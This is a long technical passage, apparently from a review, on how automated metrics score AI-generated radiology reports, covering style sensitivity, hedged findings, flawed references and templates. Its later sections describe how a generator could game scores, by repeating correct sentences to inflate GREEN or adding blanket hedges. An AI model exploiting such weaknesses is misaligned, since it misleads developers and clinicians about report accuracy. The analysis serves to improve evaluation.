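The study tested seven metrics: BLEU-2, BERTScore, CheXbert, RadGraph, two versions of RadCliQ, and FineRadScore. Only FineRadScore used a large language model, GPT-4, as a judge. The other six gave significantly better scores at every hospital when the reference was in the candidate's style. FineRadScore, which in this study simply counted the lines that needed correction, showed no significant difference at any hospital.

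Style may still have affected FineRadScore. At all six hospitals, it gave slightly better scores when the reference was in the candidate's style. If style made no difference, all six differences would be in the same direction only about once in 32 times. The effect on rankings was clearer. Banerjee and colleagues had a doctor count the errors in each candidate, and they used Spearman's correlation to measure how well the scores agreed with those counts.

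| Hospital | FineRadScore, original references | FineRadScore, rewritten references |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Lebanon | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Taiwan | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Saudi Arabia | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| United States | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| Germany | 0.34 | 0.69 |

Agreement rose at five hospitals and fell at the Saudi one, although the paper's text describes a rise at all six. A scorer can therefore give the same average score in both styles and still rank individual reports less accurately when the styles differ. Each of the other six metrics correlated negatively with the doctors at one or more hospitals, even with the rewritten references.

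The rewritten references made the task unusually easy because GPT-4 had copied most of their lines word for word into the candidates. A clinical expert checked only 10 of the rewritten reports, so some may have differed from the originals in content as well as style.

None of these studies tested CheXprompt or RadMatch. CheXprompt uses GPT-4, as does one version of FineRadScore, so it may also mistake differences in wording for errors. It might do so less often, because it is prompted to count errors rather than to write edits.

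### Why the score moves

Apart from synonyms, a score can change when the content doesn't because scorers differ in where they separate one finding from the next. Suppose a candidate report has one significant error and also correctly states "No effusion, pneumothorax or fracture." If GREEN's judge model counts that sentence as three matched findings, the score is 3 / 4 = 0.75. If it counts the sentence as one finding, the score is 1 / 2 = 0.50. A generator that writes three short sentences instead of one may therefore get a higher score for the same information.

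Differences of this size can matter in published comparisons. *Revisiting LLM Adaptation for 3D CT Report Generation* (2026) compares two versions of a generator on 3,039 CT scans. GREEN counted 253 more matched findings for the better version, or about one more for every twelve scans, and the paper calls this clinically meaningful. The gain may be clinically meaningful, but GREEN's count would also rise this much if the better version merely split one sentence in two in every twelfth report. RadMatch reduces this problem by letting several findings in one report match a single finding in the other.

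Radiologists also differ in how many normal findings they list. *RadAgent* (2026), which presents a chest CT report generator, found that GREEN scores can fall drastically when the reference lists many normal findings and the candidate concentrates on abnormal ones. If a candidate matches two of three abnormalities, GREEN gives it 2 / 3 = 0.67. If both reports also list the same eight normal findings, the score rises to 10 / 11 = 0.91. If only the reference lists them and the judge model counts each as a significant omission, the score drops to 2 / 11 = 0.18. CRIMSON avoids this problem by ignoring normal findings.

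In reports on CT scans of the heart's arteries, one radiologist may write "severe stenosis" (narrowing) and another "80% stenosis" for the same finding. In *A multicenter benchmark and clinically structured metric for coronary CTA report generation*, Ye, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced half of the severity words with equivalent percentages, and most of the 13 existing metrics they tested gave lower scores. Their own scorer's result didn't change, but they had designed it for these reports. A general judge model has to identify which percentages count as severe.

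Scores also depend on how the report is structured, especially when a scorer reads only one section. If the reference gives the likely diagnosis in the impression and the candidate gives it in the findings, a scorer that compares only findings may count the diagnosis as a false finding.

Finally, the judge model may change its answer for reasons unrelated to the reports. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) tested 25 judge models on general tasks, such as checking facts and rating summaries. They reworded the instructions to the judge but left the judged text unchanged. They also gave each model the same prompt twice, to separate the effect of wording from random variation.

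When the models rated summaries from 1 to 5, agreement was 18 percentage points lower when the instructions were reworded than when the same prompt was repeated. For yes-or-no questions about facts, the difference was 6 points. One Claude model gave the same rating 99.8% of the time when the prompt was repeated, but only 79% of the time when the instructions were reworded. Rewording a scorer's prompt may therefore change its scores, so the new scores can't be reliably compared with older ones.

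Tests of radiology scorers should include the same control by scoring the unchanged pair several times. Without those repeat scores, a 0.05 change after a paraphrase means little.

### What style does to a ranking

A scorer that penalises style can change how generators rank, because generators learn the style of the reports they train on. Many train on MIMIC-CXR, whose test reports then serve as the references, so the scorer may penalise their style less.

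Suppose generator A learned from the reference hospital's reports and makes 2.0 real errors per report, while generator B learned from another hospital's reports and makes 1.5. The scorer finds all of these errors, but B's wording also leads it to make an average of 0.75 false corrections per report, the rate that Huang and colleagues found for paraphrases with GPT-4. The scorer therefore counts 2.25 errors per report for B and 2.0 for A, so A ranks higher although B is more accurate. Testing on more reports from the same hospital wouldn't help, because the scorer would keep penalizing B's style.

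*Reporting Practice Matters* shows that the style of the reference reports can change how real report generators rank. The researchers used OpenAI's o3 to rewrite reference reports in up to twelve ways, such as adding headings, swapping terms for synonyms or listing fewer normal findings. A second call to o3 checked each rewrite and rejected it if the clinical meaning had changed. Radiologists then reviewed 480 pairs of original and rewritten reports and found no difference that would affect the patient's care in 98.8% of them.

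The researchers compared nine generators using nine metrics, including GREEN, CRIMSON and RaTEScore, and found that many of the metrics were sensitive enough to style to change the rankings. In their main example, they ranked the generators on MIMIC-CXR with RadCliQ, then condensed the normal findings in the reference reports and ranked the generators again. Libra fell from first place to second and CheXOne rose from third to first, although the generated reports had not changed.

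RadCliQ combines older metrics known to react to wording, so this example doesn't show how often the top-ranked generator would change under GREEN or CRIMSON. But a developer can run the same check with any scorer by rewriting the references in several styles and ranking the generators again. If the order changes, the original lead was too small to tell whether it came from accuracy or style.

Banerjee and colleagues suggest rewriting both reports in the same style before scoring them. This would remove some of the advantage of a familiar style, but it would add another model that can make mistakes. If the rewriting model turns an impossible phrase in the candidate into a sensible one, the generator gets credit for a correction it didn't make.

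Some hospitals may want the score to reflect style, because radiologists spend time rewriting correct reports that don't follow local habits. *Reporting Practice Matters* recommends choosing references in the hospital's preferred style. The score would then partly measure how well a generator follows that style, so a hospital that could easily retrain a generator on its own reports should check the generator's accuracy separately.

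## How scorers treat hedged and uncertain findings

A doctor who reads "pneumonia" in a report may start antibiotics at once, while one who reads "possible pneumonia" may want a blood test or another X-ray first. A scorer therefore needs a rule for differences in certainty. CRIMSON, RadMatch and CLEAR each have a rule of some kind, but CheXprompt, GREEN, FineRadScore and RaTEScore don't.

### Kinds of hedge

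Radiologists hedge because an image often can't settle the diagnosis. On a chest X-ray, pneumonia and atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) can look like the same pale patch, and the radiologist may not know whether the patient has a fever. Radiologists also use different hedges for different kinds of doubt.

| Kind of hedge | Example | What the radiologist is unsure about |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | "Likely pneumonia" | Whether the disease is present |
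| Differential diagnosis | "Atelectasis or pneumonia" | Which disease explains the patch |
| Failure to exclude | "Pneumonia cannot be excluded" | Whether the image is enough to rule the disease out |
| Image quality | "Lung bases poorly seen" | Whether an abnormality there would have been visible |
| Cause | "Effusion, likely from heart failure" | Why the finding is there |

A single report can mix several kinds of uncertainty. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, the reference report includes a "probable" effusion, which leaves its presence in doubt, and opacities "suggestive of compressive atelectasis", which leaves only their explanation in doubt. The candidate report includes a small pneumothorax "of uncertain significance", so its presence is definite and only its importance is in doubt.

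### How differently radiologists read the same words

While preparing labels for CLEAR, Jiang and colleagues found that more cautious radiologists tended to label a condition "uncertain" where others chose "positive", even when the evidence suggested it was likely. They therefore gave the radiologists five levels, from "confidently absent" to "confidently present".

Three radiologists then labelled 13 conditions in each of 100 reports, without seeing the X-rays. The researchers merged the five levels into positive, unclear and negative, and took a majority vote. The vote failed for 32 of the 1,300 labels, spread over 25 reports. A vote fails only when one radiologist chooses positive, another negative and the third unclear, so this happened for at least one condition in a quarter of the reports. Some of these disagreements may be slips, but they are all about how to read the text, which is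 also all that a judge model has.

### RadMatch's ladder of certainty

RadMatch has the most detailed published rules. The prompt that Corbière and colleagues print arranges common phrases on a ladder with six steps.

| Step | Phrases |
|---|---|
| 1 | "Consistent with", "diagnostic of" |
| 2 | "Suspicious for", "probably" |
| 3 | "Possibly", "may represent", "cannot be excluded", "versus artifact" |
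| 4 | "Less likely" |
| 5 | "Unlikely", "no definite", "no convincing" |
| 6 | "No", "no evidence of" |

Judging by the prompt's examples, an unhedged finding belongs on step 1. A difference of one step is minor, and two or more steps, such as "possible" against a definite finding, is major. If both findings are routine, though, a difference in certainty is at most minor.

Doubt about a finding's cause doesn't count as a hedge, because the finding itself is still definite. If a candidate gives a differential diagnosis that includes the reference's diagnosis, the judge model grades the difference as one of certainty. But the ladder has no step for "atelectasis or pneumonia", so the judge has to choose which step to use. If a report's findings and impression differ in certainty, the judge uses the impression's wording, because the doctor acts on the impression.

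RadMatch drops remarks about image quality, such as "limited evaluation of the posterior fossa", because they describe the examination and not the patient. If the reference report describes pneumonia in the right lower lobe and the candidate report says only that the lobe was poorly seen, RadMatch therefore counts the pneumonia as omitted, even if the image was poor.

The ladder can also conflict with the status rule, which labels every finding normal or abnormal. "Possible pneumonia" is abnormal and "pneumonia unlikely" is normal. "Less likely" isn't in the list, but the judge is instructed to choose "abnormal" when unsure. If it does, "pneumonia less likely" and "pneumonia unlikely" count as a complete contradiction, though they are only one step apart on the ladder.

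### Three candidates against a definite reference

Suppose the reference reads "right lower lobe pneumonia" and three candidates read "possible pneumonia", "pneumonia cannot be excluded" and "no pneumonia". Each candidate also names the right lower lobe, because RadMatch would otherwise count the missing side as a major error. The reference and all three candidates share four identically worded normal findings.

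| Scorer (best result) | "Possible" | "Cannot be excluded" | "No pneumonia" | What decides the hedged cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXprompt (0) | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 | Judge model |
| GREEN (1) | 0.80 to 1 | 0.80 to 1 | 0.80 | Judge model |
| FineRadScore (0) | 0 to 3 | 0 to 3 | 3 | Judge model |
| RaTEScore (1) | About 1 | 0.87 or about 1 | 0.87 | Tagger |
| CRIMSON (1) | 0.33, 0.50 or 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | Judge model, then a formula |
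| RadMatch (0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | Written rule |
| CLEAR (positive) | Positive | Unclear or positive | Negative | Labelling criteria |

The results for "no pneumonia" assume that the judge model recognises the contradiction and counts it as one significant error. Apart from RadMatch's, most of the results for the hedged candidates are ranges, because the published rules don't determine a single result.

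CheXprompt and GREEN use the six ReXVal error categories, none of which concerns certainty. If the reference report gives a definite diagnosis of pneumonia and the generated report says "possible pneumonia", a judge model could count this as a match, an understatement of severity, or an omission. If four other findings match and there are no other errors, the GREEN score is 5 / 5 = 1 when the pneumonia counts as a match and 4 / 5 = 0.80 when it counts as a significant omission. Ostmeier and colleagues write that GREEN can accurately assess levels of uncertainty, but their comparison with radiologists' error counts uses the same six categories, and they don't list certainty among the changes they made to reports for GREEN's training pairs.

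FineRadScore has the same six categories. Its judge model should ignore differences in style, but Huang and colleagues don't specify whether hedging counts as style. If the judge treats it as style, the line stays unchanged and adds no penalty. If the judge rewrites the line, it must also choose a severity, and the prompt's only precedent is a missed pneumonia, which is rated urgent and counts as 3.

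RaTEScore's five types include negated forms of abnormalities and diseases but no uncertain form. If the tagger marks "pneumonia" in "possible pneumonia" as a disease, the term matches the reference exactly and gets full credit. In "pneumonia cannot be excluded", the tagger might take "cannot" or "excluded" as negating the disease. If the report has five equally weighted terms and the other four match, a penalty that reduces this term's credit to 0.37 would give a score of 4.37 / 5 = 0.87, the same as for "no pneumonia".

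CRIMSON, by Baharoon and colleagues, counts certainty errors but has no threshold for them comparable to its millimetre limits for nodules, so the judge model has to decide when a hedge could change treatment. If pneumonia has the same weight as consolidation (0.5), the score stays at 1 when the judge rates a hedge about pneumonia as negligible and falls to 0.50 when it rates the hedge as a significant certainty error. The rules don't prevent the judge from also counting the hedge as underinterpretation, a separate attribute error, in which case the two penalties add up and the score is 0.33.

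CRIMSON's smaller judge model, which hospitals can run themselves, was trained on few deliberate changes of certainty. According to the model's download page, rajpurkarlab's *medgemma-4b-it-crimson*, its training pairs came from six methods, used equally often. One method altered the attributes of existing findings: location, severity, appearance, measurements, certainty or change over time. The list doesn't include underinterpretation or overinterpretation. If the six attributes were altered equally often, only about one training pair in 36 had a change of certainty, or slightly more because some pairs combined two kinds of error.

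RadMatch counts one significant error for each of the three candidates, because both hedges are two steps less certain than a definite pneumonia and "no pneumonia" reverses the status. Raising the possibility of pneumonia therefore adds as many significant errors as denying it. "Probable pneumonia" is only one step down, so it is a partial match and adds nothing to the count.

CLEAR counts "possible pneumonia" as positive. Its criteria class a condition as "likely present" if the report suggests it in uncertain language, and CLEAR then converts "likely present" to positive. The candidate and reference reports therefore get the same label even if only one of them hedges. "Pneumonia cannot be excluded" could be classed as "likely present" or as "neutral", which CLEAR converts to "unclear".

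CLEAR scores an unclear label differently from a denial. Jiang and colleagues calculate one F1 for positive conditions and another for negative ones. When the reference report includes pneumonia as a finding, an unclear label for it counts as a miss in the positive F1. "No pneumonia" counts as the same miss and also as a false denial in the negative F1.

### When the reference hedges

If the reference reads "possible pneumonia" and the candidate "pneumonia", most of these results stay the same. With equal weights, RaTEScore gives the same score when the two reports are swapped. CLEAR labels both reports positive. RadMatch again counts one error, because the reports are still two steps apart. It counts no error if the candidate reads "pneumonia cannot be excluded", which is on the same step as "possible", and one error if it reads "no pneumonia". FineRadScore would probably give "no pneumonia"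 a 3 again, since one of the prompt's worked examples rates a missed possible pneumonia as urgent.

The results change more when the reference reads "pneumonia cannot be excluded", because they depend on whether the scorer counts that as a finding. RadMatch's prompt gives this phrase as an example of an abnormal finding. CRIMSON extracts only abnormal findings, and Baharoon and colleagues' paper doesn't cover the case. If CRIMSON's judge model lists the pneumonia, a candidate with "no pneumonia" scores 0, and one with "pneumonia" scores between 0.33 and 1. If the judge model doesn't list it, the reference has no abnormal findings, so "no pneumonia" scores 1 and "pneumonia" scores −0.33.

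When the reference label is "unclear", CLEAR counts a candidate's "pneumonia" as a false entry in the positive F1 and "no pneumonia" as a false entry in the negative F1. A candidate that repeats the hedge avoids both errors but gets no credit, because neither F1 rewards a correct "unclear". Jiang and colleagues report their labelling models' accuracy only for positive and negative conditions, so the results don't show how reliably the models recognise unclear ones.

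Stating an uncertain finding as certain can lead to unnecessary treatment, while hedging needlessly can delay treatment. GEMA-Score has one error category for uncertainty that the reference doesn't express and another for uncertainty that the candidate leaves out. RadMatch puts both errors in a single certainty category, although a developer can tell which one occurred from the stored text of the two findings.

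RadMatch is stricter still for critical findings, where even a one-step difference in certainty makes the match incorrect. A mismatch between "probable pneumothorax" and "pneumothorax" is therefore a critical error. This seems reasonable for a condition that a doctor may have to treat within minutes.

The same rule applies to normal findings that answer the doctor's question. If the doctor ordered the scan to look for a pulmonary embolism, writing "no definite pulmonary embolism" where the reference report has "no pulmonary embolism" counts as a critical error. Some radiologists write "no definite" out of habit, so the rule can count a difference in style as the most serious kind of error.

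### How common certainty errors are

MetricEval-BodyCT is one of the few datasets in which radiologists recorded certainty errors separately. Certainty errors made up 14% of all errors, or about 220, and were the second most common type after false findings. Omissions were third at 9%.

These shares don't show how often real generators misjudge certainty, because Claude, which wrote the candidates, kept the reference's hedges except where it added an error. A generator that writes a report from a scan has no hedges to copy, so its certainty could differ from the radiologist's in many more places.

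The two radiologists who read each report agreed moderately well on the number of certainty errors (Kendall's tau 0.59), somewhat better on omissions (0.66) and much better on false findings (0.82). None of the scorers did well on certainty errors. Their tau values were 0.09 for GREEN, 0.06 for RadMatch, 0.01 for CRIMSON and −0.05 for RadFact, all compatible with no relation.

The comparison is unfair to the scorers, however, because it uses each one's overall result for the report. A good scorer should rate a report with many false findings badly even if it has no certainty errors. A fairer test would compare the number of certainty differences that RadMatch marks with the number that the radiologists marked. Corbière and colleagues note that they didn't score any metric on such counts. Only 40 of the 100 studies had candidates that differed in their number of certainty errors, so even the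 fairer test would be imprecise.

### Evasion and honest doubt

There is a good case for penalising hedges. "Pneumonia cannot be excluded" is true of many chest X-rays, and a generator could avoid being marked down for missed pneumonia by adding the phrase to every report. The doctor would then have to order more tests or ignore the warning. Giving hedged statements full credit would reward generators for adding such phrases.

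Corbière and colleagues describe chat-style answers with hedged, unsupported findings from MedGemma 27B, which came last of ten generators on both MIMIC-CXR and IU-Xray, a collection of mostly normal chest X-rays. On IU-Xray, it averaged 0.57 significant errors per report from statements that the reference didn't support, compared with 0.09 for MAIRA-2. Corbière and colleagues don't report how many of those statements were hedged. But RadMatch counts "possible nodule" as an abnormal finding, so hedging doesn't prevent an error from being counted when the reference mentions no nodule.

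The same rules also penalise a generator for justified uncertainty. Suppose 100 X-rays show a similar faint patch, and the references report pneumonia in 30 cases and no pneumonia in 70. A generator that can't tell them apart writes "possible pneumonia" every time, which is a fair description of the images. RadMatch counts an error in all 100 reports, 30 for being too hesitant and 70 for raising a disease that the reference rules out. The generator would make fewer errors by always writing "pneumonia" (70) or always writing "no pneumonia" (30).

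This is an extreme case, because radiologists would hedge many of those references themselves, and "possible pneumonia" would then match. But it shows a limit of comparing reports one pair at a time. A second generator might write "possible pneumonia" on 100 X-rays of which only 3 have pneumonia in the reference. RadMatch would again count 100 errors, although this generator overstates the risk of pneumonia and the first one doesn't. CLEAR would count 30 correct positives for the first generator and 3 for the second, but only because it ignores the word "possible". Each generator would get the same result if it asserted pneumonia outright in every report.

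A single reference report can't show which of two levels of confidence was justified. The radiologist may have written "pneumonia" after reading about the patient's fever or looking at an earlier X-ray that the generator never received. The generator's "possible pneumonia" could then be the right conclusion from the image alone, or it could be a failure to recognise an obvious pneumonia. The wording of both reports would be the same in either case.

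### What a calibration test would need

A generator is calibrated if the confidence its phrases express matches how often it is right. If "probable pneumonia" means a chance of about 70%, about 70 of every 100 patients with that phrase in their report should have pneumonia. Testing this requires many cases and some evidence of who had the disease.

A CT scan soon after the X-ray, the later course of the illness or a panel of radiologists would provide better evidence than the wording of the reference report alone. But doctors tend to order a CT when the X-ray was doubtful, so a test that used only patients who had a CT would contain too many difficult cases.

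The researchers would also have to decide what percentage each phrase should stand for. RadMatch's ladder ranks phrases but doesn't assign them percentages, and the disagreements over CLEAR's labels suggest that radiologists wouldn't all choose the same percentages. A survey of the doctors who receive the reports could provide a range for each phrase.

Each phrase then needs enough examples. If a generator uses a phrase n times and the disease is present in a share f of those cases, the 95% margin of error is roughly

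margin = 1.96 × √(f × (1 − f) / n)

With f at 0.30, 100 examples give a margin of error of 9 percentage points, and reducing it to 5 points takes about 320. The MIMIC-CXR test set on which Corbière and colleagues compared generators has 2,347 studies. If a generator wrote "possible pneumonia" in 3% of them, that would give about 70 examples and a margin of 11 points, enough to distinguish a 30% chance from a 3% chance but not from a 25% chance. Pooling different diseases would provide more examples, but overconfidence about one disease could then offset excessive caution about another and hide both.

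The test has to include reports that deny the disease and reports that never mention it. Otherwise, a generator could look well calibrated by hedging only in easy cases and omitting the disease from the rest.

Calibration isn't enough. Suppose 20 of 100 patients have pneumonia. A generator that gives every patient a 20% chance is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help identify which patients have it. The Brier score can reveal this problem. It averages the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the disease is present, 0 if not), so lower is better. This generator gets 0.16. A second generator gives 20 patients a 70% chance, and 14 of them have pneumonia. It gives the other 80 a 7.5% chance, and 6 of them have it. It is equally well calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.10 because it separates likely cases from unlikely ones.

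A simpler test would check only whether pneumonia is most common where the generator asserts it, less common where it writes "probable", and least common where it writes "possible". This needs no agreed percentages, and RadMatch's records already contain the hedged text of every finding, so a developer would only have to add the outcomes. The test would detect a generator that hedges at random, but not one that gets the order right while using "possible" for a 2% chance. Running it on the reference reports as well would show how far radiologists' own hedges can be trusted as a standard.

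## Normal statements, flawed references and the unseen image

The radiologist who wrote the reference can also be wrong, and not only about how certain a finding is. The main scorers never receive the image, so they count every important disagreement with the reference as the generator's mistake and every agreement as correct.

### When the reference is wrong

Suppose an X-ray shows a moderate left pleural effusion and a nodule, but the radiologist reports only the effusion. A second X-ray shows only a moderate left effusion, but the radiologist writes "right" instead of "left". In both cases, a candidate that makes the same mistake as the reference gets a perfect result, and a correct candidate doesn't.

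| Reference's mistake | Candidate | GREEN | CRIMSON | RadMatch errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omits the nodule | Reports the effusion and the nodule (correct) | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |
| Omits the nodule | Reports only the effusion | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Names the wrong side | "Left" (correct) | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Names the wrong side | "Right" | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The GREEN scores assume that its judge model labels each difference significant and doesn't count a misplaced effusion as a match.

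A chest CT that Corbière and colleagues use to demonstrate RadMatch may be a real case of the first kind. The generator reported a catheter running from the oesophagus into the stomach, which the reference doesn't mention, and RadMatch counted it as one of four significant errors. But the patient had a breathing tube, and patients with breathing tubes often have feeding tubes too. A radiologist who thinks the catheter was there can overrule that one error in RadMatch's record, though only the scan would show whether it was.

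Mistakes in references are not rare, as the ReFiSco reviewers' corrections to radiologists' own impressions showed.

CRIMSON gives expected findings no weight, so some gaps in the reference do not affect its score. Baharoon and colleagues' RadJudge test includes references with such gaps. Weighting cannot help when the radiologist who wrote the reference overlooked a nodule, because a generated report that correctly mentions the nodule reads the same as one that invents it, and a real nodule matters as much as an invented one.

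### Three policies on normal statements

Scorers also need a rule for normal findings that only one report mentions. Suppose a doctor inserts a central line, a thin tube that runs through a large vein towards the heart. The needle can puncture the lung, so the doctor orders an X-ray to check the tube and rule out a pneumothorax. The reference reads: "Central line in good position. No pneumothorax. Lungs clear. Heart size normal." One candidate report leaves out "no pneumothorax" and another leaves out "heart size normal".

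| Scorer (best result) | Without "no pneumothorax" | Without "heart size normal" |
|---|---|---|
| GREEN (1) | 0.75 or 1 | 0.75 or 1 |
| CRIMSON (1) | 1 | 1 |
| RadMatch, told about the insertion (0) | 1 critical error | 0 |
| RadMatch, not told (0) | 0 | 0 |

GREEN can count normal statements as matches, but a candidate report gets the same credit for a normal statement that answers the doctor's question as for one that merely mentions the heart. If the candidate omits either statement, the judge model decides whether the omission is significant, and it has to infer from the two reports alone why the doctor ordered the X-ray.

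CRIMSON ignores both omissions, which keeps differences in reporting style out of the score. It passed all three of RadJudge's cases about normal findings, though these cases follow CRIMSON's own rule. CheXbert passed two, and the other scorers, including GREEN, passed none.

A report can therefore leave the doctor's question unanswered and still score 1. Radiologists call a normal statement that answers such a question a pertinent negative. RadMatch counts an average of 0.65 significant findings per reference in IU-Xray, the collection of mostly normal chest X-rays. Half of these findings are pertinent negatives, which CRIMSON would ignore.

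Of the three, only RadMatch has a written rule that separates the two omissions, because its tiers depend on the reason for the examination. If a dataset lacks that reason, "no pneumothorax" counts as routine even after a procedure.

RadMatch also lets two normal statements match if their scopes overlap, however detailed each one is. "No acute abnormality in the chest" would probably match "no pneumothorax" and avoid the error. This rule is fair to radiologists who write briefly. In *Reporting Practice Matters*, the choice between listing every normal finding and condensing them is treated as an ordinary difference in reporting style. But the rule also benefits a generator that writes the same general sentence for every patient.

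None of the three scorers gives a candidate credit for including "no pneumothorax" if the radiologist forgot to write it. They also count no error if both reports say "no pneumothorax" about a patient who has one.

### A report written without the image

Corbière and colleagues used a normal template to measure how much the generators gained from the images. For chest X-rays, they took the normal findings section that appeared most often, word for word, in each dataset's training reports. They then scored that text as the report for every test patient. The CT templates were similar, but two combined common sentences from several reports.

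The table gives RadMatch's significant errors per report for the template and two generators on each of two datasets. Merlin-CT contains abdominal scans.

| Dataset and report | Missed or contradicted findings | Unsupported or misstated claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR, normal template | 2.48 | 0.05 | 2.53 |
| MIMIC-CXR, CheXagent-2 (best) | 1.45 | 0.63 | 2.08 |
| MIMIC-CXR, MedGemma 27B (worst) | 2.09 | 1.22 | 3.31 |
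| Merlin-CT, normal template | 5.34 | 0.00 | 5.34 |
| Merlin-CT, nnFoundationViT (best) | 4.07 | 1.31 | 5.38 |
| Merlin-CT, M3D-LaMed (worst) | 5.35 | 3.24 | 8.59 |

On MIMIC-CXR, three of the ten generators beat the template and seven did worse. On CT, Corbière and colleagues tested 13 generators on up to four datasets each, which gave 41 results. Two were better than the template, one was level with it, and 38 were statistically worse.

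The template does well because it makes almost no false claims, and RadMatch counts a false claim and an omission equally. To beat the template, a generator has to add more correct findings than false ones. If a false claim counted half as much as an omission, seven of the 41 CT results would beat the template; if it counted a quarter as much, 13 would. Seven others would lose at any weight, because their generators missed at least as much as the template did.

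On MIMIC-CXR, the template correctly conveyed 13% of the significant findings, compared with 49% for CheXagent-2. It would also describe a chest with a large tumour as normal, so we can't conclude that it is safer for patients.

Other scorers differ in how highly they rate an uninformative report. GREEN ranks the template first on three of the four CT datasets, while CheXbert's labels rank it last on both chest CT datasets. *RadRef* describes a similar test with an empty report on 150 chest X-ray studies. The empty report outscored MAIRA-2's report in 1.0% to 90.7% of studies, depending on the metric, even though the metrics agreed with radiologists similarly well on ReXVal. Good agreement on ReXVal therefore doesn't show how a scorer will rate an empty report.

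### Could the unsupported claims be true?

The template comparison relies on the references, so some claims that RadMatch counts as false may be findings that the radiologist left out. Corbière and colleagues calculated that, for the best generator to tie with the template, 3% of its unsupported claims would have to stop counting as errors on Merlin-CT, 43% on CTRG-Chest and 69% on AMOS-MM.

If the claims were true findings, about half as many would be enough, because each one would remove an error from the generator's count and add an omission to the template's.

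The 3% is for nnFoundationViT, which was already level with the template, but some of the 38 worse results are also close. On CT-RATE, a set of chest scans, HoloCT-4B made 2.19 errors per report against the template's 2.11, and 0.60 of its errors were unsupported claims. It would tie with the template if 13% of those claims (0.08 / 0.60) weren't counted as errors, or if about 7% were true. Better references could therefore change the count of 38.

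Correcting flawed references probably wouldn't make most of the generators look much better, because many of their unsupported claims have little to do with the scan. The generator Merlin reported a hysterectomy (removal of the uterus) in 86% of the Merlin-CT studies whose reference describes a prostate. CT-CHAT reported collapsed lung tissue in 57% of the CT-RATE studies whose reference mentions it and in 49% of those whose reference doesn't.

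### Comparisons with images the generator never received

None of the generators in the template comparison received an earlier study, but they were scored against references containing words such as "new" and "decreased".

The two comparison categories that GREEN takes from ReXVal depend on an earlier image that the scorer doesn't have, and the scorer can't determine whether the generator had it.

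Suppose the reference reads "small left effusion, unchanged", but the generator was not given the earlier X-ray. If its report describes the effusion correctly and leaves out the comparison, the scorer counts the omission as an error. If the report adds "unchanged", the scorer misses that the comparison was made up, because it detects an invented comparison only when it differs from the reference.

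Such statements can be specific. In one *RadRef* example, a report generated by MAIRA-2 described the removal of a chest tube and enlarged lymph nodes on an earlier PET-CT scan. The radiologist's report mentions neither. A scorer could flag both statements as unsupported, but checking whether they were true would require the patient's records.

Errors that concerned only comparisons had little effect on the CT results. RadMatch normally counts a major error when a candidate fails to say that a finding is new or growing. When Corbière and colleagues excused such errors, no generator's count fell by more than 0.11 per report. The only one of the 41 outcomes to change was nnFoundationViT's on Merlin-CT, which went from level with the template to slightly better. They don't give the same figures for chest X-rays, where the effect could be larger because hospital patients often have several X-rays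 in a few days.

Developers could remove comparisons with earlier studies from the reference reports. Ostmeier and colleagues took some of GREEN's training reports from MIMIC-PRO, a dataset from research on removing such comparisons. But if the whole reference report reads "No change since yesterday", removing the comparison leaves nothing to score against.

### What a second reader or an image check would add

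The best argument for using reference reports is that no other expert judgement exists on this scale. Scoring ten generators on the 2,347 MIMIC-CXR studies means marking 23,470 reports, whereas the two radiologists who annotated reports for *RadRef* read 200 each. The radiologist who wrote a reference report also saw the image and often knew things about the patient that no scorer knows.

Random mistakes in the references may not change a ranking much, because they raise every generator's error count. But they penalize a generator more if it reports findings that radiologists missed. Suppose the references omit an average of 0.3 significant findings per report, and one generator reports half of them while another reports none. The scorer would count 0.15 extra errors per report against the better generator. For comparison, the gap between CheXagent-2 and MAIRA-2 on MIMIC-CXR is only 0.20.

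CheXagent-2 made about 1,480 unsupported or misstated significant claims on MIMIC-CXR (0.63 × 2,347). A second radiologist could measure this effect by checking only a random sample of 200 against the images, which would give the share of true claims to within about 7 percentage points.

That check would not reveal findings that both reports omit. To find those, the second radiologist would have to read the whole image, preferably before seeing either report, and that reading would still be another opinion. In the *RadRef* study, the two radiologists compared the generated report with the radiologist's report for each image and agreed only modestly on which omitted more (Kendall's tau of 0.39).

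*RadRef* itself is an attempt to automate the image check. Its program asks an image-reading model about 69 possible findings and gets a probability for each. If that probability is I, the report earns

I − 0.75 for stating the finding

0.25 − I for denying it

0 for not mentioning it

The program then weights the results by their relevance to the doctor's question and by the model's confidence. In the paper's example, the model gave a pleural effusion a probability of 0.80. The radiologist's report received credit for mentioning it, and MAIRA-2's report, which left it out, received none. After weighting, that credit was only 0.01, while both reports received 0.08 for correctly stating that there was no pneumothorax.

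When judging which report omitted more, *RadRef* agreed with the radiologists somewhat less than they agreed with each other (0.30 against 0.39). Unlike the text-based scorers, it can rate the radiologist's report and the generated one by the same standard. But it doesn't check the side, severity or change of a finding, so it would miss the "left" and "right" mistake in the earlier example. It also can't score findings outside its list.

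The image-reading model also makes mistakes, and replacing it with another model lowered agreement with radiologists on ReXVal from 73.1% to 68.6%. A more cautious system could use it only to flag findings that it rates as likely but neither report mentions, and have a radiologist check them. However, if the image model and the generator were trained on the same X-rays, both may miss the same faint nodule, which would then not be flagged for review.

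## What each formula pays a generator to write

Developers can use any of these scores as a reward, the number a generator is trained to increase. Training then favours whatever raises the score, and reading the image more accurately is only one way to do that.

The calculations below, which don't come from the scorers' papers, apply the published formulas to invented reports. They show what a formula would reward, not what any trained generator has done. Unless stated otherwise, they assume that a false finding and an omission each count as one significant error and that the judge model makes no mistakes.

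### Repetition

Suppose a candidate report has four matched findings and four significant errors, so its GREEN score is 4 / 8 = 0.50. If the generator writes each correct sentence twice and the judge model counts every match twice, the score rises to 8 / 12 = 0.67. Three copies would raise it to 12 / 16 = 0.75.

A generator can raise its score without identifying which of its sentences are correct. Suppose the four errors are two false findings and two omissions, and the generator repeats the whole report. The matches and false findings both double, but the omissions don't, because an omission has no sentence in the report to repeat. The score is then 8 / (8 + 4 + 2) = 0.57, which is still higher than 0.50.

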